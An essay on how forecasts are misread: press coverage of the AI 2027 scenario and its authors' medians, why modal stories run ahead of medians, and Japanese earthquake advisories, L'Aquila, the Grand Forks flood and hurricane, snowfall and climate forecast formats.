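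The group's third complaint was that The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had implied that the forecast at the top of the model's website was Kokotajlo's view, when it was based on Lifland's settings. Lifland's and Kokotajlo's medians for AGI were about four years apart. The complaint is harsh on The Independent, which attributed 2034 to the group's model and separately gave Kokotajlo's own estimate as "around 2030". Its fault on this point was to leave out what he expected around 2030, so readers saw two dates for what looked like the same event. Inc, which the group didn't list in this complaint, wrote that "Kokotajlo forecasts superintelligence will land in 2034". That looks like the error the group was describing, unless his own date also happened to be 2034.

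The Independent's headline has another problem that the group didn't raise. It says an expert warned in a "doom timeline" that AI could be the last technology humanity ever builds. The expert, Oxford AI safety researcher Fazl Barez, had nothing to do with the timeline and told the newspaper he disagreed with it. His warning also applied only if people fail to make AI safe.

### The authors' share of the blame

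The group conceded part of its second complaint, saying the comparison was wrong "but tricky since we didn't report our new mode or old medians very ...". A journalist writing in January 2026 had a scenario with 2027 in its title and a new website showing dates in the 2030s. To compare like with like, he would have had to find the old medians in a blog post or on social media. The group also changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings first. Lifland told AXRP that his own had appeared there because he was the model's first author, and that the group had noted this beside the graph, but Kokotajlo was better known.

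The team chose the year partly for convenience. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 since December 2022, so the story was set at his median when the team started drafting in January 2024. He moved his median to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. By then, Lifland said, moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have been a lot of work. That is understandable in a story whose events depend on one another, but the year in the title was therefore an old median, kept because it was also a mode.

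People who complained about the title had a good case, because the title is the one part of a document that everybody sees, and readers take a bare year in it as the claim. Lifland told AXRP that some readers fixed on 2027 exactly "or were annoyed if it didn't represent our median viewpoint". He agreed that the name had helped to draw attention to the date, more than the team had expected. The team wrote two endings partly because they worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were, but the title had no similar safeguard.

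In the title's defence, a scenario has to be set at some time, and its authors wanted to make definite predictions that people could check. Lifland also thinks that many readers correctly concluded that superhuman AI could come soon. I think these are good reasons to put dates in the text, but weaker reasons to put one in the title. The authors should have expected readers to take "AI 2027" for their central estimate. But nothing they wrote justified Inc's report that the world would end in April.

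### Why the likeliest story is a fast one

Even when its authors' median is up to date, a story of this kind will usually have events happen sooner than that median. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI must pass through four stages. Each will probably take six months (60%) but may run into trouble and take eighteen (40%), independently of the others. If her story follows the likelier course each time, all four stages are finished in two years. That is the single most likely sequence, but like the ten-step dam story it is improbable, with a 13% chance.

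But at least one of the four stages will probably run late. The chance that all four are finished within three years is only 48%, so her median is four years, twice the two years in her story. She has made no mistake, and it is correct to call the story her most likely one, but readers are wrong to assume that she expects events to take only as long as they do in the story.

The same thing happens when an author represents each stage by its median instead of its mode. Lifland told AXRP that his medians for full coding automation and for AGI were three years apart, yet his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years. Each date has a long tail of late outcomes, and the tails add up. An author who starts at Lifland's median date for coding and adds the median gap will place AGI nearly two years before Lifland's median for AGI.

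Lifland also raised the problem that a story made of the most likely steps contains no surprises. If there is a 3% chance each month of some extraordinary event, the most likely course in any given month is that none happens, so the story never includes one. But the chance of at least one over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027 is 63%. The team tried to allow for this, and Lifland thinks they should have included more wild events, though each would have given critics something to mock.

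A story that leaves out surprises is too smooth, but it is too fast only if most surprises cause delays. A war or a strict new law would cause a delay, but the speed-up that METR estimated in 2026 was a surprise in the other direction.

### Science fiction, or a bit slow

The Independent reported that Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a prominent critic of AI forecasts, compared the scenario to a Netflix thriller and called its narrative "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". When Kokotajlo moved his median to 2030, Marcus was among the sceptics who claimed victory, according to the Marketing AI Institute. He had argued from the start that the doomsday scenario would not happen by 2027, and he lamented that the US had built national policy around a flawed timeline.

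This victory was odd because the authors, too, had thought from the start that AGI probably wouldn't arrive by 2027. They disagreed with Marcus about the size of the remaining chance, which they put at about one in five and he presumably put close to zero. A forecaster who moves her median from 2028 to 2030 has changed her mind a little, but she hasn't conceded that 2027 was impossible. Lifland told AXRP after the revision that Kokotajlo still gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. The disagreement also couldn't be settled before that year began.

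"Fiction" is a fair description of the form, because the authors had to invent details that they thought improbable. For instance, they had to say exactly what goals the AI ends up with, and Lifland recalled giving their choice a probability of perhaps 10 or 20%. Any account of the future in that much detail will contain many absurd ones, so picking out one does little damage to the forecast. But Lifland also said the team chose a story partly because it feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument, and that feeling may make the scenario seem more likely than it is.

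The best reply to the charge of fantasy is to check the scenario against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared its numerical predictions with what had happened by February 2026 and found that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so something predicted to take six months was taking about nine. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. With more data, the estimate rose to about 75% in July, and the August update gave a range of 70 to 90%. At 75% of the pace, coding would be fully automated in mid-2027. The forecast has been somewhat too fast, but it is far from mumbo jumbo, since many people expected no such progress in AI.

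The authors were grading their own predictions, though, and the result depends on how they combine them. In the February exercise, averaging over categories of prediction gave 58 to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75%. They also acknowledged errors. The scenario had China merging its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, which hadn't happened. The biggest error was in predicting how prominent AI would become in public opinion, since the survey they had chosen to measure this showed no progress. A blogger who writes as titotal had earlier found faults in the model behind the dates. Lifland told AXRP that the team had changed the model in response, though he thought titotal was too dismissive of this kind of forecasting.

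Some evidence comes from outside the group. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a range of forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. The leaders of AI companies were the main exception, and were only a little too optimistic. Todd has an interest in the answer, because he had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, and people had accused him of believing the companies' hype. He reports that his own numbers were too low. His scores are evidence against the claim that fast forecasts in general were hype, but they don't show whether an intelligence explosion will follow, let alone whether it would end as the story does.

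The charge of scaremongering is about motive, and the authors are more vulnerable to it because they campaign for slower AI development. Another essay, in July 2026, proposed ways to delay superintelligence, and the November forecast calls it "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow work at the frontier. Like the people judging sticks in Barnett and colleagues' experiment, a suspicious reader will assume that the authors are showing him the most alarming date they could find.

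The record of their median forecasts is the best evidence that Kokotajlo and Lifland weren't trying to frighten the public. Kokotajlo's median fell from around 2070 in 2018 to 2027 in December 2022, more than two years before the scenario appeared. Lifland's was about 2060 in 2021, when he assumed that people drawn to AI safety were biased towards early dates. In 2025 both men publicly moved their medians to later dates. This somewhat damaged their reputations, and they had no reason to do it if they wanted to frighten people. However, Lifland moved his median to 2035 in mid-2024, and he attributes part of that change to "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines", the kind of influence he had once tried to correct for.

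The articles show how journalists took the date, and Lifland's remarks show how he thinks readers took it, but neither measures what readers understood. A survey could ask people who had read the scenario, or only a headline about it, what chance its authors gave to superhuman AI by the end of 2027. At publication the right answer was roughly 20%. Someone who said 90% would have made Inc's mistake, while someone who said 20% but thought that estimate absurd would be disagreeing with the authors, as Marcus does.

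The right answer is now much higher, which leaves the group in an awkward position. In 2025 it published a story set in 2027, but its medians were later. By November 2026 its central estimate for automated AI research was 2027, but newspapers had told its audience in January that 2027 was off. The rest of the title, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, adds to the difficulty because "After all" suggests that Lifland and colleagues had predicted 2027, dropped it and come back to it. Inc had told its readers in January that they had predicted 2027 and dropped it. If governments or companies slow AI development, as Lifland and colleagues hope, 2027 may pass without the event, and the forecast will look wrong to anyone who has forgotten that it was conditional.

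## Surveys and field studies of earthquake and flood forecasts

Nobody has surveyed the readers of *AI 2027*, but Japanese researchers have asked thousands of people how they interpreted an official earthquake forecast, starting the day after its release. These people faced a real danger, unlike the volunteers who read about an invented volcano. Their answers are harder to interpret than experimental results, partly because the researchers couldn't control what people had seen on television.

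The forecast concerned the Nankai Trough, an undersea trench off Japan's Pacific coast. It produces an earthquake of about magnitude 8 or more every 100 to 150 years, most recently in 1944 and 1946. The Earthquake Research Committee, a government panel, estimates how likely the next one is. Separately, the Cabinet Office estimates how much damage the worst one could do, so that towns can prepare.

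### A likely earthquake and a worst-case toll

Kyodo News' *Chance of Japan's Nankai Trough megaquake raised to 80%* (2025) reported that in January 2025 the committee put the chance of a magnitude 8 to 9 earthquake within 30 years at about 80%, up from a range of 70–80%. That March, the Cabinet Office estimated that a Nankai earthquake could kill up to 298,000 people.

The two figures describe different earthquakes. The death toll assumes a magnitude 9 that breaks the whole trough, which would release about 30 times as much energy as a magnitude 8. Naoshi Hirata, who chairs the committee, explains in the Seismological Society of Japan's *地震学的視点で捉える南海トラフ地震の臨時情報と防災対策のこれから* (2026), a collection of papers on Nankai forecasts, that the committee's probability covers everything from magnitude 8 to 9 and that it has not directly estimated the chance of a magnitude 9. If one in ten of these earthquakes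 were a magnitude 9, a share chosen only for illustration, the chance of one within 30 years would be about 8%. Even that earthquake would kill 298,000 people only if the fault slipped in the worst places, at a bad hour, and people were slow to leave the coast.

News reports often combined the chance of an earthquake with its possible severity. The Watchers' *Japan updates ‘megaquake’ preparedness plan following revised risk for Nankai Trough earthquake* (2025) gave a probability of "up to 82 percent" and a toll of 298,000 deaths in one sentence. AFP (2025) reported a 75 to 82% chance and wrote in the next sentence that such an earthquake could "kill several hundred thousand people". A Fortune (2025) story about the 82% chance also mentioned waves over 30 metres high, a figure from a 2012 estimate for small islands. The Jerusalem Post's headline began *'82% chance of disaster'* and mentioned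 an earthquake only afterwards. Tokyo Weekender (2025) was more careful and gave 298,000 as the toll "if a magnitude 9 earthquake occurs".

Almost all of these statements are accurate because they use "could" and "up to". But readers who combine them will think there is an 80% chance of 300,000 deaths, which nobody has forecast. Those who believe it have mistaken a worst case for the expected outcome, while those who find it incredible may reject the 80% too, dismissing a central estimate as scaremongering.

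In the same collection, Toshitaka Baba reports that people sometimes stop preparing altogether when the worst case would leave them little time to escape. He describes a district of Kaiyo, a town in Tokushima, where the worst-case tsunami arrives in four minutes and reaches 8 metres. The shaking would last several minutes, leaving about one minute to escape. Residents would have a better chance in the magnitude 8 earthquakes that happen far more often.

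The 80% estimate had its own weakness, which few people outside seismology knew about. It came from a model in which a larger slip in one earthquake means a longer wait for the next. Seismologists inferred the slips from how far past earthquakes had raised a harbour at Muroto. The lift in 1946 was fairly small, so the model predicts that the next earthquake will come soon. In September 2025 the committee allowed for errors in the harbour records and widened the estimate to "60 to 94.5 pct or higher", according to Jiji Press' *Japan Revises Nankai Trough Megaquake Probability* (2025). It also published a figure of 20 to 50% from a model without the harbour data, the first time it had listed two probabilities, according to Science Japan's *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025).

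The committee had already run both kinds of model in 2013, getting 60 to 70% from one and 6 to 30% from the other, Kenji Satake explains in the Seismological Society's collection. It put only the higher range in its main text and annual updates. In 2025 the committee said it couldn't tell which model was scientifically better, but thought it should stress the higher figure to encourage preparation, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Should We Cancel Trips to Japan?*. So a resident who suspected officials of choosing the more alarming number would have been right, although in 2025 they chose it openly and for a defensible reason.

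The revision also gave newspapers a new top figure. The Nation's headline *Japan updates probability of Nankai Trough megaquake to as high as 90%* (2025) makes it look as if the danger had grown since January, although the committee had said that it hadn't.

### What residents made of the August 2024 advisory

On 8 August 2024 a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck at the south-western end of the Nankai Trough. Two and a half hours later the Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first "megaquake caution" for the trough. For a week, officials asked people to check their preparations and otherwise go on with daily life.

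The agency's evidence was that, of 1,437 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more worldwide between 1904 and 2014, six were followed within a week, and within 50 kilometres, by one of at least magnitude 7.8. That is about one in 240. An 80% chance over 30 years, spread evenly, comes to about one in 1,000 in any given week, so the danger had roughly quadrupled but was still very small.

Katsuhiko Ishibashi, a seismologist who wants the government to abolish the advisories, objects that the six cases came from places such as the Kuril Islands and Vanuatu, whose geology may have little in common with Nankai's. He also finds the threshold arbitrary. In January 2025 another earthquake struck near the August one, but it measured 6.7 on the agency's scale for these decisions, below the threshold of 7.0, and the agency announced that the danger had not risen. His criticism is fair, but the advisory would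 have been only slightly more alarming if the true figure had been two or three times higher.

Naoya Sekiya of the University of Tokyo surveyed 9,400 people online from 9 to 11 August. He reported in *南海トラフ地震臨時情報における住民の反応*, a presentation to a government working group, that about 81% had heard of the Nankai Trough earthquake advisory. Among those in the official risk area who had heard of it, 33% thought a big earthquake would hit where they lived and another 44% expected a smaller one. When he asked for a probability, about 46% of those who had heard of the advisory said 50% or more, and only about 19% said less than 10%.

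Sekiya's question didn't mention a period, so these answers may not be the huge overestimate they appear to be. Someone who answered 80% may have been remembering the 30-year figure, which was then 70 to 80%. Others may have answered around 50% because they had no idea. Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin showed in the 1990s that people often say "fifty-fifty" for that reason, and 50 to 59% was the most common range in Sekiya's survey.

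In *2024年8月の南海トラフ地震臨時情報の効果*, Ohtani and Hayashi asked about the chance of a great earthquake within one week. They had asked a similar sample almost the same question a year earlier, and Hayashi reports in the Seismological Society's collection that he repeated it twice in 2025.

| When people answered | Period in the question | Share who said 50% or more |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023, before any advisory | One week | 62% |
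| 9–11 August 2024, during the advisory | None | 46% |
| 20–22 August 2024, just after it | One week | 30% |
| January 2025 | One week | 50% |
| July 2025 | One week | 48% |

Within days of the advisory ending, 31% of people in the seven prefectures that Ohtani and Hayashi analysed chose either 1% or 0.1%, the two options on either side of the official figure. This was an improvement, but by January half the public again thought that such an advisory meant at least a 50% chance. The committee's 80% was in the news that month, and people may have confused it with the advisory's figure, though nobody has tested this.

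Most of the mistakes were therefore overestimates. People thought an improbable disaster was likely, which fits the severity effect. The name "megaquake caution" probably contributed, since it describes the disaster without indicating its odds. Ohtani and Hayashi suggest replacing it with something like "strengthen earthquake preparations".

The wording of a survey can also change how common the mistake looks. In November 2024 Shinya Yasumoto, a colleague of Sekiya's, asked people to choose what kind of information the advisory had been. Yasumoto's *南海トラフ地震臨時情報における住民の反応、フォローアップ調査* gives preliminary results: only 19% of those in the risk area said they had taken it for a prediction, and 75% correctly chose a higher probability than usual. A correct answer doesn't show that someone knew whether the probability was 0.4% or 40%.

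### What residents did

People took the advisory calmly, which raises doubt about whether nearly half the public really believed that a great earthquake was as likely as not. Of the people in the risk area who told Sekiya they had heard the advisory, 21% had checked their stocks of food and water, 9% had checked that their furniture was secure and 6% had looked up a tsunami shelter or the route to it. About 20% had done nothing, not even looked for more information.

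Their behaviour is poor evidence of what they believed, because officials had told them to carry on as normal. Sekiya thought this advice had made a stronger impression on people than the warning, according to Jiji Press' *8割認知も2割「行動せず」 南海トラフ臨時情報* (2024). Similarly, *How the public and professional partners make sense of information about risk* (Kashefi and Walker, 2009) describes experiments in which residents understood the probabilities in American hurricane warnings well, but decided whether to evacuate mainly by what local officials advised.

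Yasumoto (2026), in *令和６年８月の南海トラフ地震臨時情報発表に伴う住民の反応と課題*, gives the final results of the November survey, which show that people who had already prepared did more and the rest did very little. In the risk area, 35% of those who already stored water for emergencies bought more, while 10% of those who stored none bought some. Fewer than 5% of people with unsecured furniture secured any. He concludes that the advisory widened the gap between the prepared and the unprepared.

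Travel was the exception, as 36% of the 598 people who had trips planned that week changed or cancelled them. The share was only slightly lower for trips outside the risk area (32%) than for trips inside it (38%), which suggests that many people were responding to a general sense of danger rather than to where the risk was. Shops in Tokyo, most of which is also outside the area, ran short of rice and bottled water.

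The Japan Times (2024) reported that more than 60% of the municipalities at risk told the Cabinet Office that they too had been confused about how to respond. Baba describes a survey of 96 care homes in which 11 had tried to move their residents out early, which this level of advisory doesn't call for.

Baba fears that people will stop responding if everyone learns that the great earthquake follows only about once in a hundred advisories. Ohtani and Hayashi's results give him some support. After the advisory, people had a better idea of the odds, but fewer said they would buy supplies or secure furniture next time, whatever the probability. Sekiya replies that even a small probability is worth preparing for when the toll could exceed 100,000. Multiplying the probability by that worst-case toll would repeat the newspapers' mistake, but the argument still holds with a more modest toll, because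 a 0.4% chance of 20,000 deaths in a week is equivalent to 80 expected deaths, and checking a cupboard takes almost no effort.

In December 2025, after a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off Aomori in northern Japan, the agency issued a similar advisory for Hokkaido and the Sanriku coast, and explained that in the worst case an earthquake as large as the one in 2011 could follow. Yasumoto surveyed another 9,400 people within two days. In the area where officials wanted people to act, 28% of those who had heard of the advisory had checked their supplies and 16% had checked their furniture. Both figures are somewhat higher than in August 2024, but he still doesn't think the advisory worked.

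### What people say afterwards

Ohtani and Hayashi doubt their most encouraging result. They asked people in late August to recall the probability they had in mind on 8 August, and by then everybody knew that no great earthquake had come. People's memory of what they expected drifts towards what happened, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Officials and newspapers had been repeating the low odds since the first night, yet three in four of the people Sekiya surveyed that week expected an earthquake of some size. Ohtani and Hayashi suspect that a quiet week may have lowered people's estimates more than the explanations did. The rebound in January is consistent with this, but it would also be consistent with people having understood the explanation and then forgotten it.

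People's memories of what they did are no more reliable. In Sekiya's August survey, 21% of those in the risk area who had heard the advisory said they had checked their supplies, and 9% said they had bought water. In Yasumoto's preliminary results from November, the figures were 33% and 19%. Some people may have acted after Sekiya's survey closed on 11 August, and some may have misremembered, reporting what they ought to have done. The samples also differed, because Sekiya put speed first and ended up with two-thirds men and very few people in their twenties. The share who remembered hearing of the advisory fell from 83% to 75% between the surveys.

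People's stated intentions can also mislead. In 2023, nearly 60% of Ohtani and Hayashi's respondents said they would check their emergency bags if officials announced an 80% chance of a great earthquake. In 2024, only about a quarter did. Ohtani and Hayashi take this as a sign that people overstate their intentions. They are probably right, but the comparison is unfair because the actual chance in 2024 was 0.4%, not 80%.

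Surveys like these are good evidence of what people had heard and which words confused them. Changes between surveys that asked the same question in the same way, such as Hayashi's, are also informative, because most of the errors should stay constant. The surveys are much weaker evidence of what anyone believed at the time, and they can't show what people would have done without the advisory. To measure beliefs, researchers need to ask before the outcome is known, as Sekiya did, and to specify the time period in the question.

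### Aftershock forecasts and L'Aquila

The Japanese advisory described one outcome without giving its probability. Forecasters in the United States and New Zealand have tried describing several. After a large earthquake, the US Geological Survey may publish three scenarios, with a probability for each over a stated period. In the most likely scenario, aftershocks continue but become less frequent, and none is as large as the first earthquake. A less likely scenario includes another earthquake of similar size, and the least likely includes a larger one. GeoNet, New Zealand's earthquake monitoring service, also published scenarios with probabilities after the magnitude 7.8 Kaikōura earthquake of 2016.

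In this case the central outcome is the calm one, so people are unlikely to call it alarmist. They may instead take it for a promise, but presenting worse scenarios beside it makes that less likely.

New Zealand researchers led by Julia Becker talked to residents and officials about the aftershock forecasts they had received during the Canterbury earthquakes of 2010 and 2011. Engineers and emergency managers could use tables of probabilities, while many residents wanted to know what the numbers meant for them, and sometimes wanted reassurance more than numbers. These needs changed as the months passed. This kind of research shows what people find useful, but it doesn't measure whether they can tell a most likely scenario from an upper limit.

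People can also misread the period a forecast covers. Emma Hudson-Doyle and her colleagues found that when people read that a volcano might erupt within a certain time, they tended to think an eruption was more likely towards the end of it. If people read aftershock forecasts in the same way, they will expect the danger to rise when it is falling. The rate of aftershocks is roughly inversely proportional to the time since the main earthquake, so if a forecast issued one day afterwards covers the next week, about a third of the aftershocks should come on the first day and only 6% on the last.

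The 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, central Italy, shows what can happen when officials give the public only the calm scenario. Small earthquakes had been shaking the city for months when a government commission of scientists met there on 31 March. A large earthquake was improbable, but Bernardo De Bernardinis, a senior civil protection official, told a television interviewer that the tremors were a favourable sign because they were releasing energy, and agreed that people could relax with a glass of wine. Six days later an earthquake killed about 300 people. Some bereaved relatives said their families would normally have gone outside after a strong tremor but stayed in because of what they had heard. A court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter, though an appeal court later cleared the scientists and shortened his sentence.

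The relatives' accounts are also memories formed after a disaster, and nobody can check how many people would have left. But the official message was clearly wrong, because it changed "unlikely" to "safe" and left out the worse outcomes.

### Forty-nine feet at Grand Forks

For weeks before the April 1997 flood on the Red River, between North Dakota and Minnesota, the US National Weather Service predicted a peak of 49 feet at Grand Forks, according to MPR News' *Flood forecasting improves after 1997 disaster* (2007). The river reached 54 feet, and 50,000 people had to leave their homes.

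The forecast of 49 feet was unremarkable, since the river had reached nearly that height in 1979 and the city had coped. Residents and officials believed the forecast and prepared for it. By Nate Silver's account in *The Signal and the Noise*, the city's levees could hold back about 51 feet, and the Weather Service's past forecasts had been off by up to about 9 feet either way. If 9 feet marks the limits of a 90% range and the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of the river passing 51 feet was more than one in three, and of its reaching 54 about one in six. The Weather Service didn't publish that margin because, Silver writes, its staff feared the public would lose confidence in the forecast.

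In *Who decides?*, Roger Pielke Jr. (1999) examined how people had used the 49-foot flood outlook. Some local decision-makers had taken 49 feet as the exact height to expect, some had allowed a margin of a few feet, and others had understood it as the highest the river would reach. Silver reports that some residents also took it for a maximum. Morss and Wahl (2007), in an ethical analysis of the case, and *Caveant admonitus (“Let the forewarned beware”)*, a review of the whole warning system, both treat the communication of uncertainty as a central problem.

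The outlook itself encouraged people to think of 49 feet as a ceiling. It gave two central estimates, about 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell and 49 feet if the weather was normal. Neither allowed for a wet spring or for errors in the forecast, but people who see two numbers tend to treat the higher one as the bad case.

Of the real cases, Grand Forks is the closest to the mayor who hears "five years" and thinks he has been told the worst. Ministers in 2020 doubted the Covid figures, and many people who dismiss climate or AI forecasts distrust the forecasters, but there is little sign of either kind of disbelief in Grand Forks. A city that thought the Weather Service was exaggerating would have prepared for less than the forecast 49 feet. Grand Forks prepared for slightly more, as people do when they trust a number and want a margin of safety.

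The case also shows that people can mistake a forecast's central estimate for its upper limit even when the forecast isn't dramatic, as with a familiar height from a source they trust. A frightening number may well make the error more common.

The height of the levees can't show whether people more often mistook 49 feet for an exact prediction or for a maximum, because either mistake could have led them to build to the same height, with two feet added for safety. The height also depended on money, time and existing defences. Researchers asked people how they had understood the outlook only after the river had flooded their city. By then, many of them blamed the Weather Service, and it is easier to remember being told the river wouldn't go above 49 feet than to remember not asking how far off the outlook might be.

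## Formats that keep the middle and the extremes apart

Before the Grand Forks flood, the Weather Service published a predicted flood height but not how far off such forecasts usually were. US forecasters now publish the margin of error for snow, hurricanes and storm surges, and researchers have compared many ways of showing it. A mayor needs to know both the central estimate and how likely the bad case is. Many formats make one of these clear but obscure the other.

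### A number beside the word

The simplest change is to print a number next to the likelihood word. In an experiment by Budescu and colleagues, readers who saw the number inside the sentence came closest to the IPCC's meanings. Readers who could click to see the IPCC's table did only a little better than those with no help. Budescu and other colleagues later found the same advantage for numbers in the sentence in samples from 24 countries.

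The order of the word and the number also matters. When the number comes after "unlikely", people still apply the word to outcomes that no model projects. Jenkins and colleagues report that writing "20% likelihood (unlikely)" nearly eliminates this problem, so a planner stressing that her worst case is improbable should put the number first.

Jenkins and colleagues also describe two earlier studies that compared words with numbers. In one, people were more willing to take a medicine when its side effects, each with a chance of 14% or less, were described in numbers rather than words. In the other, more people recommended evacuating from a volcano when they read a numerical range such as 73–83% than when they read the equivalent words. So numbers made a small danger less alarming and a large one more alarming. This fits Budescu's finding that readers interpret likelihood words as closer to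 50% than writers intend.

People who receive forecasts mostly want numbers. In one survey, 75% of people in hurricane-prone areas preferred words and numbers together. But Ido Erev and Brent Cohen found in 1990 that people who like to receive numbers prefer to give their own forecasts in words, which may be why so many experts still write "unlikely".

### Odds on both sides

If the engineer says "The dam is as likely to fail before five years as after", the mayor knows the chance of an earlier failure, so he can't consistently treat five years as the worst case. The OBR describes its budget forecasts in much the same way. But people often say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea, so the mayor may think the engineer is guessing. She can add odds that a guesser wouldn't offer, such as a nine in ten chance that the dam will fail within 14 years.

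None of the experiments described here gave people such a sentence about a drastic forecast, but one study tested what happens when a graph leaves out one side. In *Designing Graphs to Communicate Risks*, Stone, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2017) asked 296 students to imagine living near Fort Ord, a closed army base in California with unexploded ammunition in the ground. The students read that between none and 10 of every 100 construction workers would come across ammunition, depending on which of four depths they dug to. Half the students saw bars showing only the workers who would come across ammunition, and half saw bars that also showed the workers who would be safe. Both groups saw the same printed numbers.

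Students who saw only the workers in danger were more afraid, thought the danger more likely and made more cautious choices, but they understood the size of the risk less well. An official who wants people to take care therefore has a reason to leave out the safe majority, but doing so will mislead them. The digging risks were small, so the experiment applies most directly to worst cases. Half of the outcomes are worse than a dramatic median, so showing both sides of it might well increase alarm.

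### Labelled low, middle and high figures

The National Weather Service's *Snow Amount Potential* page gives an expected snowfall, a high-end amount with a one in ten chance of more, and a low-end amount with a nine in ten chance of more. In an example from *Probabilistic Snowfall*, a public guide from the agency, Jackson, Wyoming is expected to get 2.5 inches but could get as little as 1 or as much as 4. According to the guide, forecasters are more confident when the low and high amounts are closer together.

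The format is good, but its labels are careless. The page also calls its high-end figure the "Maximum Potential Snow Accumulation", although one storm in ten should exceed it. It gives odds for both ends but none for the middle. *The NWS Probabilistic Snowfall Forecast Experiment* explains that the forecasters treat their official figure as the mode, so the chance of more snow than "expected" may not be 50%. Leaving out the middle odds does little harm when the range is 1 to 4 inches and the middle is 2.5. But when the middle figure is itself alarming, readers most need to know its odds.

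Offices have also used the same words for different percentiles. One National Weather Service forecaster illustrated the "low end" and "high end" of a weekend snowfall with the 25th and 75th percentiles, while noting that the official graphics use the 10th and 90th. A reader who applied the official odds to the forecaster's range would put the chance of snowfall above the high end at one in ten, when it was one in four.

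*Summary of Decision‐Maker Focus Groups, Simulations, and User Journey* (2018) describes research on these graphics with the Weather Service's partners, when 80 forecast offices were due to produce them. Such research shows what professionals find useful, and they get more practice with the graphics each winter than the public does.

People can also misunderstand what a range describes. The National Weather Service's Fort Worth office stopped displaying temperature ranges as brackets because many people took the two ends for the day's high and low. Sonia Savelli and Susan Joslyn had found that people made the same mistake in experiments published in 2013, even when the graphic came with a key.

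The best evidence on labelling the extreme comes from hurricane forecasts. In *Developing Experimental Probabilistic Intensity Forecast Products for Landfalling Tropical Cyclones*, Eicher, Halperin and colleagues (2025) showed 1,058 Florida residents a forecast for an invented storm. One group saw the standard map. Four others saw new graphics that gave the "strongest reasonable" intensity for each stretch of coast, meaning the strength the storm had a 10% chance of exceeding when it came ashore.

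People who saw the new graphics were better at saying how strong Judy could reasonably be, but worse at saying how strong the forecasters expected it to be. The two effects cancelled out, and every group averaged about two correct answers out of four. None of the graphics stated the expected strength at landfall, so people had to work it out, and the new graphics also showed them a more extreme figure. The standard map had an H, for hurricane, near the coast, which many people seem to have taken for the answer. Publishing only a well-labelled worst case can therefore make the central estimate harder to find.

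Eicher and colleagues revised the graphics after talking to emergency managers, broadcasters and designers. According to a summary by Embry-Riddle, the lead author's university, the new version paired a "most likely landfall intensity" with the strongest reasonable one. In a second survey, it improved understanding of some parts of the forecast, and nearly 90% of people said they wanted at least some percentages in weather forecasts. The team also changed other things, including the colours, so the pairing may not explain all of the improvement.

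Even when people read a range correctly, a wide one can make the forecaster sound unsure. In *Climate scientists’ wide prediction intervals*, Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues showed people forecasts from two teams of scientists. For example, one team predicted warming of 1.1 to 6.4°C and the other 2.2 to 5.4°C. Only about 40% of people chose the wider range when asked which was more likely or more certain to be correct, although it contains the narrower one.

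### Scenarios with odds attached

A forecaster can instead describe several outcomes and give a probability for each, as earthquake agencies do for aftershocks. The probabilities matter because, as Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed in 2005, people who divide probability among a list of outcomes tend towards equal shares. Trained decision analysts did this too. If an official publishes a mild, a middling and a terrible scenario without odds, readers may therefore give the terrible one a probability of nearly a third. The Covid Inquiry's call for planning with several scenarios would carry this risk unless officials also said how likely each one was.

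Even experts have trouble keeping a set of probabilities consistent. For *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts*, researchers asked 217 policymakers at the Paris summit how likely warming by 2100 was to fall in each of four ranges that together covered every possibility. Only 18% gave probabilities that added up to 100%. It is safer for forecasters to supply all the probabilities, adding up to 100%, than to supply one and trust readers to work out the rest.

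Too many numbers also cause problems. Two of Eicher's graphics came with a larger table that gave the chance of Judy reaching each hurricane category. People called it cluttered and overwhelming. Those who saw it beside a coloured map were also less likely than users of the standard map to agree that Judy would probably hit Florida, although every graphic showed the same track. Yet people with the larger tables got the expected strength right more often than everyone except users of the standard map, presumably because they could find the most likely category.

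### The line and the edge of the hurricane cone

Forecasters have learned a lot from the hurricane cone about how people misread graphics. The cone, which the National Hurricane Center has published since 2002, shows where the centre of a storm may go over the next five days. Forecasters build it by drawing a circle around each expected position, large enough to contain two-thirds of their errors over the previous five years. In 2026 the Atlantic circle for five days ahead has a radius of 200 nautical miles. At each forecast time, the storm's centre has about a one in three chance of being outside its circle, and the winds and floods can reach much further.

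For years the standard version also had a thin black line down the middle. Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Misinterpretations of the “Cone of Uncertainty” in Florida*, studied the case of Hurricane Charley in August 2004, when that line ran through Tampa Bay for more than a day as the storm approached. Charley instead came ashore at Punta Gorda, about 70 miles south of Tampa, with winds of 145 mph. The director of the Hurricane Center, who later joked that his tombstone should read "Don't focus on the skinny black line", pointed out that the area had been inside the cone for four days.

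A survey after Hurricane Charley found that 53% of people in the most exposed zones around Tampa Bay had evacuated, compared with 31% in similar zones on the south-west coast, where the storm struck. About half of those who stayed on the south-west coast said they would have left if the storm had seemed to be heading straight for them. This suggests that the forecast affected their decisions, but they were answering after the disaster, and evacuation orders, housing and experience of earlier storms also affect who leaves. Broad and colleagues don't claim that the forecast track line caused the difference.

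The Weather Service asked the public to choose among the original, a version with dots but no line, and a version with coloured circles. Of 962 respondents, 540 chose the original, 201 the circles and 121 the dots. They were volunteers, and many presumably used the website regularly. One complained of having "mentally connected the dots", which defeated the purpose of removing the line.

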